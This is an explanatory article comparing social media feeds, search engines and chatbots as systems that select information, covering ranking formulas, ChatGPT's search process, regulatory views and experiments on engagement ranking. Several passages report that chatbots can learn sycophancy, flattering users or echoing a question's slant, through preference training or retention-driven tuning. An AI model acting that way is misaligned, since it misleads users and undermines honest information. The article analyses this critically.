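# What research and regulation of feeds and search engines teach about chatbots that select information

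## How feeds, search engines and chatbots choose what people see

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed. A search engine selects and orders web pages in response to a query. Since about 2015, researchers have run experiments on both, and regulators, especially in the European Union, have written rules for them, because people can read only a small fraction of what is online and the order in which they see it strongly influences what they learn. Chatbots, which are conversational assistants built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text), now do part of this work. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an election or a heat pump gets a few paragraphs of prose instead of a search engine's list of web pages. How much of the older research and law applies to those paragraphs is still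 in dispute, largely over what each kind of system does between receiving a request and displaying a result.

A very large number of people already use chatbots to look for information, but far fewer use them for news. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its users at 1.2 billion and its "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's volume. That fraction is OpenAI's own count of questions that send ChatGPT to the web, and traffic data show a different result, according to *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 24% of people in six countries used generative AI weekly to look for information in 2025. The best source on news use is the institute's 2026 Digital News Report, which surveyed almost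 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main news source. Social media and video networks reach 54%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The most common news use of chatbots is asking a follow-up question (42% of users), ahead of getting the latest news (35%).

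### Feeds

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented feed, because the company has published much of its ranking code. When someone opens the For You timeline, the software first gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and put the number of candidates at about 1,700. Some come from accounts the user follows. The software finds the rest among other accounts' posts, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. All other posts on X are excluded before ranking begins.

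Next comes prediction. For each candidate, a model estimates the chance that this particular user will react in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model covered ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Replying and retweeting were among them, and so was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, which a user may do without meaning anything by it. The system then has to boil the predictions down to one number per post. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's rule as a weighted sum:

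S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that kind. The feed sorts posts by S, highest first, a method called engagement-based ranking.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from this user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.35. Post B ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it. If the reply weight were 2, with the same probabilities, Post A would rank higher, with a score of 0.12 to Post B's 0.11.

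The user and the posts were the same in both results. Li and Gao explain that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that a predicted "not interested" click also had a high weight in 2023, and that platforms change their weights often. Any published set of weights therefore becomes outdated.

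Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that the system has flagged as unsafe. A final step mixes in advertisements and other modules. The system makes other adjustments between these steps. By default, for instance, the 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user does not follow. If Post B came from such an account, its score would fall from 0.35 to about 0.26, which is still higher than Post A's.

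These systems now use language models too. The 2025 code used Grok, X's own model, to annotate and moderate posts and to help rank them. A rebuilt version followed in January 2026. According to *X algorithm*, a technical description from xAI, which develops Grok, a model derived from Grok now makes the predictions and has replaced all the hand-designed features. The last step is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

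The alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It involves no prediction, and what users see depends mostly on whom they choose to follow. Experiments on how engagement-based ranking affects people therefore usually use it as the baseline.

### Search engines

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler follows links and downloads web pages. From these the engine builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, much like the index of a book. Modern engines also store a numerical representation of what each page is about, so a search for "car repair" can find a page on fixing automobiles.

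A search engine finds pages that match a query and ranks them using signals such as how closely each page fits the query, how many other sites link to it, how fresh it is and where the searcher is. The user sees titles with short extracts. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries and nearly every time got nine or ten ordinary results from Google, the number on its first page.

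People contribute more to the selection when they use a search engine than when they use a feed. They state what they need in a query, whereas a feed has to infer it from their past behaviour. They also make the final selection by choosing which link to open and deciding whether to believe what it says.

### Chatbots

A chatbot can answer from its training alone or use generative search, which means retrieving web pages and writing an answer from them. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes much of this process.

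ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking through the results, send "CHS-114 conference 2025". The second query includes a term, CHS-114, that the researcher never typed and that ChatGPT picked out of the first results.

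ChatGPT can send its queries to outside search engines. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as one that may receive queries from business and university accounts. OpenAI also keeps its own indexed and cached web content, according to its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. A site is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it allows OpenAI's crawler. OpenAI says only that it ranks results using "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information.

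Retrieved pages are usually far longer than the answer needs, so these systems tend to cut them into passages and give the language model the ones that best match the question, along with the user's words. The model then selects again as it writes a single answer, choosing which points to include and how firmly to state them, and cites some of the sources. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, with web search switched on, and it cited a median of three sources per answer. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, cited seven on average but appeared for only 57.8% of the queries.

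Without a search, most of those steps disappear. The model composes its answer from its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer selected the sources months earlier, when it decided which text to collect for training, and the model keeps no record of which document each fact came from. Its parameters hold no information about events after the training data end. When Huang and colleagues put the same 11,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini with the search tool off, the answers averaged 87 words, compared with 140 with it on. More importantly, readers of the shorter answers have no list of pages to check them against.

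#### Human ratings, system instructions and memory

Whichever route the answer takes, three other influences bear on it. The deepest is preference training. A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers add a stage in which raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The raters may be people, or other models that follow written guidelines. In the classic version of the method, a separate "reward model" learns to give every answer a score r, such that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

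P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters would be equally likely to pick either. They would pick an answer that scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

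Like the feed formula, this training method turns human reactions into a number and favours whatever scores well. But a feed calculates new scores at every visit, from predictions about one user, whereas the reward score is used during training to shape a single model that everybody then uses. Raters also judge an answer on request, which is more deliberate than pausing over a post. Their judgments may still be unsound. If they favour answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree, which researchers call sycophancy.

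Much of a chatbot's content moderation also happens through this kind of training. Appel (2024) points out in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that social media moderators tend to act after publication, and that people can often see when a post or account has been removed. A chatbot's developer builds limits into the model beforehand. Because the user still gets a reply, they may not notice that the model has avoided something.

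System instructions are text that the company running the chatbot puts before the user's message. They can cover tone, forbidden subjects, when to search, or how to handle a contested political question. Changing them is cruder than retraining the model but quicker, because a new sentence can change answers for every user the same day.

Memory is information that a chatbot keeps about a user and applies in later conversations. In its basic form, the system stores short notes and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it replies. The model stays the same for everyone. Memory can also change what the chatbot searches for. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco. When they ask for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". This is clearly what the user wants for dinner, but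 it also means that two people can type the same words and set off different searches, and that steakhouses are excluded before any results are ranked.

### Who can see each choice

| System | Point of selection | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Which posts become candidates | The platform; outsiders can see part of the method if the code is public |
| Feed | Weights on predicted reactions | The platform, and the public if it publishes them |
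| Feed | Which posts the filters remove | The platform |
| Feed | Final order | Each user, for that user's own feed |
| Search engine | Which pages enter the index | The search company; site owners can check their own pages |
| Search engine | Ranking signals and their importance | The search company |
| Search engine | The list of results | The person searching, who can also page down to lower-ranked results |
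| Chatbot | Training data and preference ratings | The developer |
| Chatbot | System instructions | The company running the chatbot, and the public if it publishes them |
| Chatbot | Saved memories | The developer and the user, though their effect on one answer is hard to trace |
| Chatbot | Whether to search | Usually the user, from the presence of citations |
| Chatbot | Rewritten queries | The developer and any search partner that receives them |
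| Chatbot | Pages retrieved and passages kept | The developer; the user sees the cited pages and sometimes further links |
| Chatbot | Content and wording of the answer | The user, who does not see the versions the model could have written |

The entries for feeds make them look somewhat more transparent than they are. X has published more than most platforms, but Bekavac and Mayer still found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even the 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts is only a default, which X can override in production without changing the public code.

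Feeds and search engines show users items they can compare. A user can scroll further, or wonder why the eighth result was not first. A chatbot's user can open the pages it cited, which OpenAI advises because citations can be wrong or out of date. Finding the pages that ChatGPT read but did not use is harder, because the user would have to repeat a search whose queries ChatGPT wrote.

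## Three views of what carries over to chatbots

Everyone in this debate agrees that chatbots select information, but they disagree about what to compare a chatbot with. Those who hold the continuity view see chatbots as the next social media, built by similar companies under similar pressures, and expect most of the old lessons to apply. Those who hold the different-medium view point out that a chatbot gives a private answer to a question somebody chose to ask. They think this removes much of what made feeds harmful, and that chatbots may even pull people back towards shared facts. The single-answer view comes from researchers who study search engines. They worry about one synthesised answer replacing a list of sources, however the company makes its money. Hardly anyone discussed below uses these names, and several people have made good arguments that support a view they do not hold.

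### The continuity view

The most systematic comparison is by Appel, whose paper on the lessons of social media regulation appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. She drew up 21 features of a medium, some of them from a list that the psychologist Herbert Clark made in 1996 to describe face-to-face conversation. She then marked each feature as present or absent in social media and in generative AI such as ChatGPT. Twelve match. Both media record what users do, learn their preferences over time, cover any subject and hide how they reach decisions. The other nine differ:

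| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Is itself the user's conversation partner | Yes | No |
| Connects users with each other | No | Yes |
| Works as a dialogue by default | Yes | No |
| Usually presents a single output | Yes | No |
| Serves content without end | No | Yes |
| Serves many purposes | Yes | No |
| Moderates content mostly out of the user's sight | Yes | No |
| Moderates content before the user receives it | Yes | No |
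| Lets users send and receive at the same time | No | Yes |

Appel concludes that, for the purposes of regulation, these are mostly "differences in degree, and not differences in kind". The table alone can't support that conclusion, because its yes-or-no marks don't measure degree and counting them gives every feature the same weight. Some of the twelve matches, such as a near-instant response or a user and a server in different places, would also hold for online banking. The nine mismatches include endless content, links between users and the single output, which are the features most central to the rival views.

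Her better argument is about moderation. Both kinds of company have to decide what to allow, on every subject, using software that outsiders can't easily inspect, and somebody will accuse them of bias whatever they decide. Facebook has been accused of suppressing conservatives since the mid-2010s. Google was accused of bias in early 2024, when its Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Appel sees no evidence that the charge against social media was true, whereas several studies have found that chatbots lean left. She therefore first recommends borrowing measures that social media companies have already tried, such as explaining to users why they see something, setting up an independent oversight board and giving researchers access. These measures work much the same way for a single paragraph as for an endless feed, so "degree" seems right in this respect.

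Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, argue that social media harmed society through five attributes, all of which AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. They add that none of these is evil in itself and that the danger depends on who uses it and for what.

Advertising is central to Schneier and Sanders's account. The early web had no easy way to take small payments, and its users expected things to be free, so companies sold ads and then needed to keep people on their sites. Schneier and Sanders expect advertising to be worse in chatbots, because many people have learned to scroll past the ads on a results page, but someone who asks a chatbot which toaster to buy can't tell whether it named a brand on merit or because the manufacturer paid. (OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since early 2026 and promises that they do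 not influence the answers.) Advertising also leads to surveillance, because advertisers pay more to reach people they know more about, and an assistant good enough to act on someone's behalf has to know a great deal about them. That knowledge makes it hard to leave, because a person who has spent two years teaching an assistant their habits will not want to start again with a competitor, especially if they have come to think of the assistant as a friend.

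Virality carries over less well. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI makes falsehoods easy to produce, and they cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. But those posts needed a social network to spread, and an answer in a private chat reaches only one person. Monopoly also carries over less well. Leaving Facebook is hard because everyone else would have to leave too, while people can leave a chatbot individually because they don't use it to reach each other. Data portability (letting people take their data to a competitor), one of the remedies Schneier and Sanders favour, should work better for chatbots than for social networks, because users can export an assistant's notes about them but can't bring their friends to a competing network.

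Brady and Finkel, psychologists at Northwestern University who study political division, make the most careful version of the argument from advertising. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they write that the platforms polarised America unintentionally, because they sought to maximise engagement and divisive posts turned out to be engaging. An AI company could likewise cause harm without bad intentions. Suppose that a slightly more agreeable version of a chatbot brings people back slightly more often, and that the company keeps whichever version does so. After enough rounds, the chatbot will flatter its users, even though no advertiser has influenced its answers. Brady and Finkel therefore think that OpenAI's promise about ads would not solve this problem, even if the company kept it to the letter.

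Kaffee and Pistilli (2025) raise the same worry from the standpoint of privacy in *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let’s Learn from Social Media Mistakes*. They observe that a conversation with a chatbot has no visible audience and no public post to regret, so people confide their illnesses, debts and politics. They argue that assistants compete for intimacy, whereas older advertising competed for attention. Both articles use incentives to predict what an advertising business will do to chatbots, and neither documents a case where it has already distorted an answer.

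Other lessons concern governments and could hold even if chatbots are nothing like feeds. Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, list the missteps they see in the governance of social media. Policymakers treated innovation as the guiding principle, relied on companies to regulate themselves and never created a dedicated regulator. These mistakes could recur with any information business that grows faster than the law adapts.

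Company rules have a similar history. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, write as members of the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. When they wrote, Meta's rules for what people may post were about 80 pages long, while its published policy for Meta AI was just over three. The Meta AI policy bans "disinformation", and Carozza and Nossel expect Meta to face all the old arguments over what the word covers.

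The law professor Gilad Abiri sees the most carrying over to chatbots. *Generative AI as Digital Media* puts search engines, social media and chatbots into one legal category, "digital media platforms", because a few global companies run all three, using algorithms and vast amounts of data to shape what the public reads. On this reasoning, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online intermediaries, suits chatbots better than the EU's AI Act, which grades AI systems by risk. Grading risks helps with measurable dangers, but Abiri doubts that it can make a source of public information trustworthy.

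### The different-medium view

The differences in Appel's table also support a less gloomy conclusion. In the usual account of how feeds do harm, somebody posts an insult aimed at the other side. Other users react, the ranking software predicts more reactions and shows the post more widely, and the author, pleased with the attention, writes another one. Each step needs something a chatbot lacks. Its answers have no author hoping for an audience, no crowd reacts to them, and nothing further appears until the user asks. According to an essay in UnHerd, anyone could go viral on social media, whereas AI tilts towards sources that elites consider credible.

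The argument so far is that chatbots remove a harm. The British philosopher Dan Williams claims they also bring a benefit, in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Conspicuous Cognition. He argues that social media democratised information by moving influence from experts and editors to everyone else, which also gave more influence to popular prejudices. Chatbots "technocratise" information, he argues, by moving influence back to experts. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that he calls them "a kind of anti-social media".

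Part of his argument is commercial. AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and a chatbot that produced partisan or false material would be a poor version of that product. It would also expose the company to legal claims and damage its reputation, a point that Roper (2026) quotes at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Carozza and Nossel, who favour carrying the lessons of social media over, strengthen the legal part of this argument. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They report that legal experts largely expect no similar protection for text that a chatbot writes. If those experts are right, an AI company can lose money over a false answer in a way that Facebook rarely does over a false post.

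The other part is psychological. Human experts are scarce and sometimes condescending, and they run out of patience. A chatbot can draw on an enormous store of knowledge to answer a person's specific doubts, at any hour and for as long as they keep asking. Williams thinks people resist experts partly because being corrected by one feels like a loss of status, and that this matters less when the correction comes from a machine. He cites evidence that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories that many observers thought were immune to argument.

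The journalist Dylan Matthews reaches a similar view through the history of media. *Pro-social media* argues that some media divide a population's sense of reality and others unify it. The printing press divided it by spreading Protestant ideas and by letting readers compare contradictory texts side by side for the first time. American network television unified it. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. Matthews groups chatbots with television, because companies train them on much the same text and they behave "basically the same way for everyone" until a user gives them context. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times similarly groups TikTok with the printing press and AI with broadcasting, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He supports this with an analysis that uses data from a US election survey.

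Matthews's example is Elon Musk's Grok, which also answers users' questions on X. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok replied that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread, and Matthews reports that rival models gave similar answers. If chatbots simply repeated their owners' politics, Grok's answer should have differed from the others. However, this is one case, and Matthews recalls that Grok is best known for calling itself "MechaHitler". Models that learn from similar text may give similar answers at first, but system instructions can change one model's answers greatly overnight.

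In some versions the user's power matters more than the expert's. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens with AI agents that compare a politician's latest statement with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements. Such checks currently take time and expertise. Page also describes a much darker scenario, modelled on the two-way screens of Orwell's *1984*.

Williams calls the thesis highly speculative, according to Hvylya, and expects only a small effect. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media. Hvylya reports that he also grants that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots might narrow the range of ideas in circulation. Television did that in its day. Americans shared a picture of reality in 1961, but it was badly slanted on segregation. Matthews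 says the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith that year for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the civil rights activists who challenged segregation on buses. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of Williams's argument. Brady and Finkel accept that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but note that the chatbots in those studies had been set up to challenge people with evidence. Ordinary chatbots tend towards sycophancy. This seriously weakens the psychological half of Williams's argument, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone won't correct their mistakes, however patient and knowledgeable it is. It weakens the commercial half less. Matthews also says that sycophancy worries him most. He suspects that it becomes dangerous for a minority of users after very long conversations,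 but admits that he doesn't know.

Roper objects that the public has exchanged media owners for AI owners with even less interest in holding the powerful to account. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* disputes the claim that everyone gets the same answer. It describes assistants that learn a person's tastes, values and knowledge and repackage information to match, until every user has their own filter bubble. Matthews's claim holds only until the user gives the system context, and a chatbot with memory supplies some of that context itself.

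The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also warns against copying old lessons and calls the comparison between AI and social media a "false equivalency", though its reasons have little to do with the medium. The continuity view assumes that earlier regulation would have made social media better. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* responds that people disagree about what "better" means, since some wanted platforms to remove more content and others wanted them to remove less. Even where people share a goal, such as privacy, Congress has failed for years to agree on how to achieve it. Rules that do get agreed can still cause harm, as when a law against online sex trafficking puts sex workers in danger. ITIF argues that if legislators can't settle these questions now, they were unlikely to have settled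 them twenty years ago, when they knew less about social media, and that they know as little about AI today as they did about social media then.

This is a good argument against confident hindsight, but it reflects an American perspective. The EU did agree on rules for platforms, and people can study how those rules have worked. ITIF accepts regulation aimed at specific harms that markets handle badly. It disagrees with Appel and Napoli mainly about whether anybody can yet identify those harms for chatbots.

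### The single-answer view

Search researchers worried about direct answers before ChatGPT existed. In *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, the computer scientist Martin Potthast described "the dilemma of the direct answer". Search engines once returned only lists of documents, then added highlighted extracts and fact boxes that saved people from reading the documents. Voice assistants read out one answer, usually without any hint that others existed. The dilemma is that direct answers are fast and convenient, but users risk errors and what Potthast calls "a reduced hypothesis space", meaning that they consider fewer possibilities before they decide. People go on using direct answers even after some spectacular failures.

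In an example from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, someone asks a system when Stanford University was founded, and it responds "1891". They don't have to scan a list or guess which page to trust, but if the date sounds slightly wrong to them, the answer doesn't show that there is another one. Leland and Jane Stanford founded the university in 1885, and it opened to students in 1891. A page of search results would probably show both years and make the reason for the difference fairly obvious.

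Shah and Bender (2022) state this view most fully in *Situating Search*, a response to proposals, mainly from Google, to replace the search index with a language model that answers like an expert. They ask whether speed should be a search system's main goal, since people search for many reasons. They borrow a scheme that classifies searches by four either-or choices: whether the searcher looks for a known item or scans what is there, wants to select something or to learn, can specify what they need or only recognise it when they see it, and wants the information itself or a description of it. These choices combine into 16 strategies, and people switch between them in the middle of a task. A direct answer suits someone who knows exactly what they want. Bender, for example, told MIT Technology Review (2022) that she is happy to ask the voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units for a recipe.

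A single synthesised answer serves some searchers badly. Shah and Bender imagine a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web holds pages from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list of results shows the tenant this range. A synthesised answer may draw on any combination of these sources but cite only one or two, so the tenant never learns the range. Someone buying a mattress may need to browse for a while to learn what mattresses cost and how they differ before they can ask a good question.

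In their third case, Bender and a friend wanted the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. After a long wait on hold, they reached a nurse who couldn't help, because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender told the University of Washington (2022) that a person might have asked about the plan first, and that a page of links would have shown that different plans had different lines, which neither of them had known to ask about.

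Shah and Bender draw several objections from such cases. A single answer seems final, while a list of links seems like a place to start. An answer can also accept a question's bad premise. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak, when it should have challenged the premise. Synthesis also hides the range of sources. People looking at a page of results can ask where they come from and what is missing, but a single paragraph gives them no "toe-holds" for such doubts. Finally, the answer may be false, which can leave the user with no obvious way to continue the search.

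The technical part of Shah and Bender's argument has aged badly. They argued that nothing in the design of language models equips them for arithmetic or for reasoning about time, but current models do both well. They were also criticising plans for systems that would answer largely from the model itself, rather than today's generative search. A current chatbot can also ask which medical plan someone has before it gives a phone number. But their objections about finality and range don't depend on the system making errors. A tenant who gets an accurate answer with good citations still sees only the helpers the system chose. Shah and Bender also anticipated the suggestion of adding a note that sources disagree, and considered it too weak. Knowing that several viewpoints exist doesn't tell anyone how well supported each one is.

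Their own example also shows how a chatbot could help, though. The tenant's list includes the predatory companies, perhaps near the top, and a careful chatbot might leave them out. Shah and Bender admit that ordinary search engines let fringe sources climb the rankings and reflect racial stereotypes back at users. Taking over users' judgement harms those who would have judged well, but it may help those who would have called one of the predatory companies. The theory provides no way to tell which kind of user is more common.

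*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) studied 21 people using AI answer engines, 17 of whom complained that they couldn't select or filter the sources. The answers often followed the slant of the question, even when the retrieved pages gave both sides. One participant felt that the system was conforming to the question even though it cited sources that covered both the negatives and the positives. A study of 21 people can't show how common this is, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that chatbots will spread expert consensus, because a system can retrieve balanced sources and still give a one-sided answer.

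*Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) points out that a system that merges sources has to either resolve their contradictions or show them. The paper suggests a possible compromise in which the system gives one integrated answer to factual questions and presents several separate viewpoints on questions of opinion. Someone would then have to decide which questions are factual, and people disagree about that on the most contested subjects.

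### Where the views agree

The second and third views differ in tone but describe the same property of chatbots. Matthews says that chatbots give everyone much the same account of the world, and Shah and Bender say that a chatbot's answer hides the alternatives. A single answer that most people accept will reduce disagreement. Whether that's good depends on how often the answer is right and how easily someone can correct it when it isn't.

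Writers also widely agree that incentives matter, and none of those discussed here regards the company behind the answer as neutral. Williams expects the profit motive to reward accuracy, and Brady and Finkel expect it to reward flattery. Both could be right about different customers, since a law firm that pays for research has little use for flattery, while someone chatting for free may enjoy it. Shah and Bender distrust the profit motive altogether and point out that societies have often run their information systems as public goods.

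All three views may overestimate the stakes for politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will go on reading little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes of opinion will remain hard to produce. The low use of chatbots for news fits that prediction. If it's correct, there is less reason for the continuity view's fears about polarisation and for Williams's hopes. The prediction doesn't affect the cases of the tenant and the nurse line, which have little to do with politics.

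### Questions that evidence could settle

Brady and Finkel warn that chatbots will repeat the damage done by engagement-based ranking, and Matthews hopes that they will reverse it. Both sides assume that the ranking did the damage, and much of the dispute rests on that assumption. Researchers can test it by moving some people to a chronological feed and comparing their attitudes with those of people who keep the ranked one. If the two groups' attitudes differ little, the warning is weaker and chatbots have less damage to reverse.

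Another question is what companies reward. The continuity view predicts that developers will train and adjust chatbots on signals of user approval or return visits, and that sycophancy will grow as advertising does. Williams's argument predicts that competition over accuracy will limit sycophancy. Documents about training and tests of successive versions of the same chatbot, or of its free and paid tiers, would help decide between these predictions.

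Matthews says that two people who ask a chatbot the same thing mostly get the same answer, but Abiri expects personalisation to produce narrower echo chambers than social media did. A sock-puppet audit, in which researchers pose as users with different traits and record what each one sees, can measure how much the answers differ. The audit has to include memory and long conversations, because a single question from a blank account is the test most likely to favour Matthews's view.

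The single-answer view includes claims about people as well as software, so testing it requires experiments on people. Researchers could give one group a chatbot and another a list of links, then measure what each group learned, how many options they considered and whether they noticed a planted error. The experiments should include people who are bad at judging sources, because Shah and Bender's argument is weakest for them and ordinary search may already serve them poorly.

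Abiri thinks the DSA suits chatbots, while ITIF wants legislators to identify specific harms before writing any rules. This legal disagreement is partly a matter of interpretation, but facts also bear on it. One can check which of the DSA's duties a chatbot could carry out as written, and which require a list of items or a user who posts things.

Any of these tests may fail if outsiders can't see enough. Appel notes that probabilistic systems such as chatbots are harder to audit than older ranking algorithms, because the same test can give different results. Conversations are also private, so researchers can't simply read what other people received. A company could test outside auditing fairly by secretly making a specific change to its chatbot's behaviour and seeing whether the auditors notice.

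## What experiments found about feeds ranked by engagement

Researchers have used two methods to look for the damage that Brady and Finkel attribute to engagement-based ranking. Some studies compare the posts that a ranked feed and a chronological feed would show the same person, and these have found clear differences. In other studies, researchers move people from one feed to the other for weeks or months and then ask about their politics. These experiments have mostly found small effects or none, though on X the result depended on whether researchers moved people to the ranked feed or away from it.

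### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and at first hid them behind an overlay. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own reaction, and if the tweet was political, they judged whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

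Earlier studies had shown that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could happen because people choose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological tweets already reflect those choices, so any extra anger in the ranked tweets comes from the ranking.

Tweets ranked by engagement expressed more anger than chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations of the chronological tweets' ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents and very slightly better about their own side. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and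 less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

In the published version, Milli and colleagues report that the survey also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. Time on the site is therefore a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they get.

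One remedy is to rank by what users say they value, known as their stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking the tweets they had. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty became the new feed, with ties broken at random. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own. But almost all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer tweets by Republicans and fewer insults to Democrats, but about as many insults to Republicans as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with the engagement ranking.

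So ranking posts by what people say they want can show them more of what they already agree with. This may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook that looked at racial or religious groups, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race on impulse but reconsider when asked, whereas they seem to favour their political allies deliberately.

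The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Platforms already use some stated preferences. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, and rankings still rely mostly on engagement.

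### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

None of this shows that a ranked feed changes anyone's politics, because participants reported how they felt about the other side right after reading a tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted. The best-known test of lasting effects took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual ranking.

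People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on it than people with the ranked feed spent on theirs. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Some of the participants' attention went to TikTok and YouTube instead, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), and both of those also rank by engagement.

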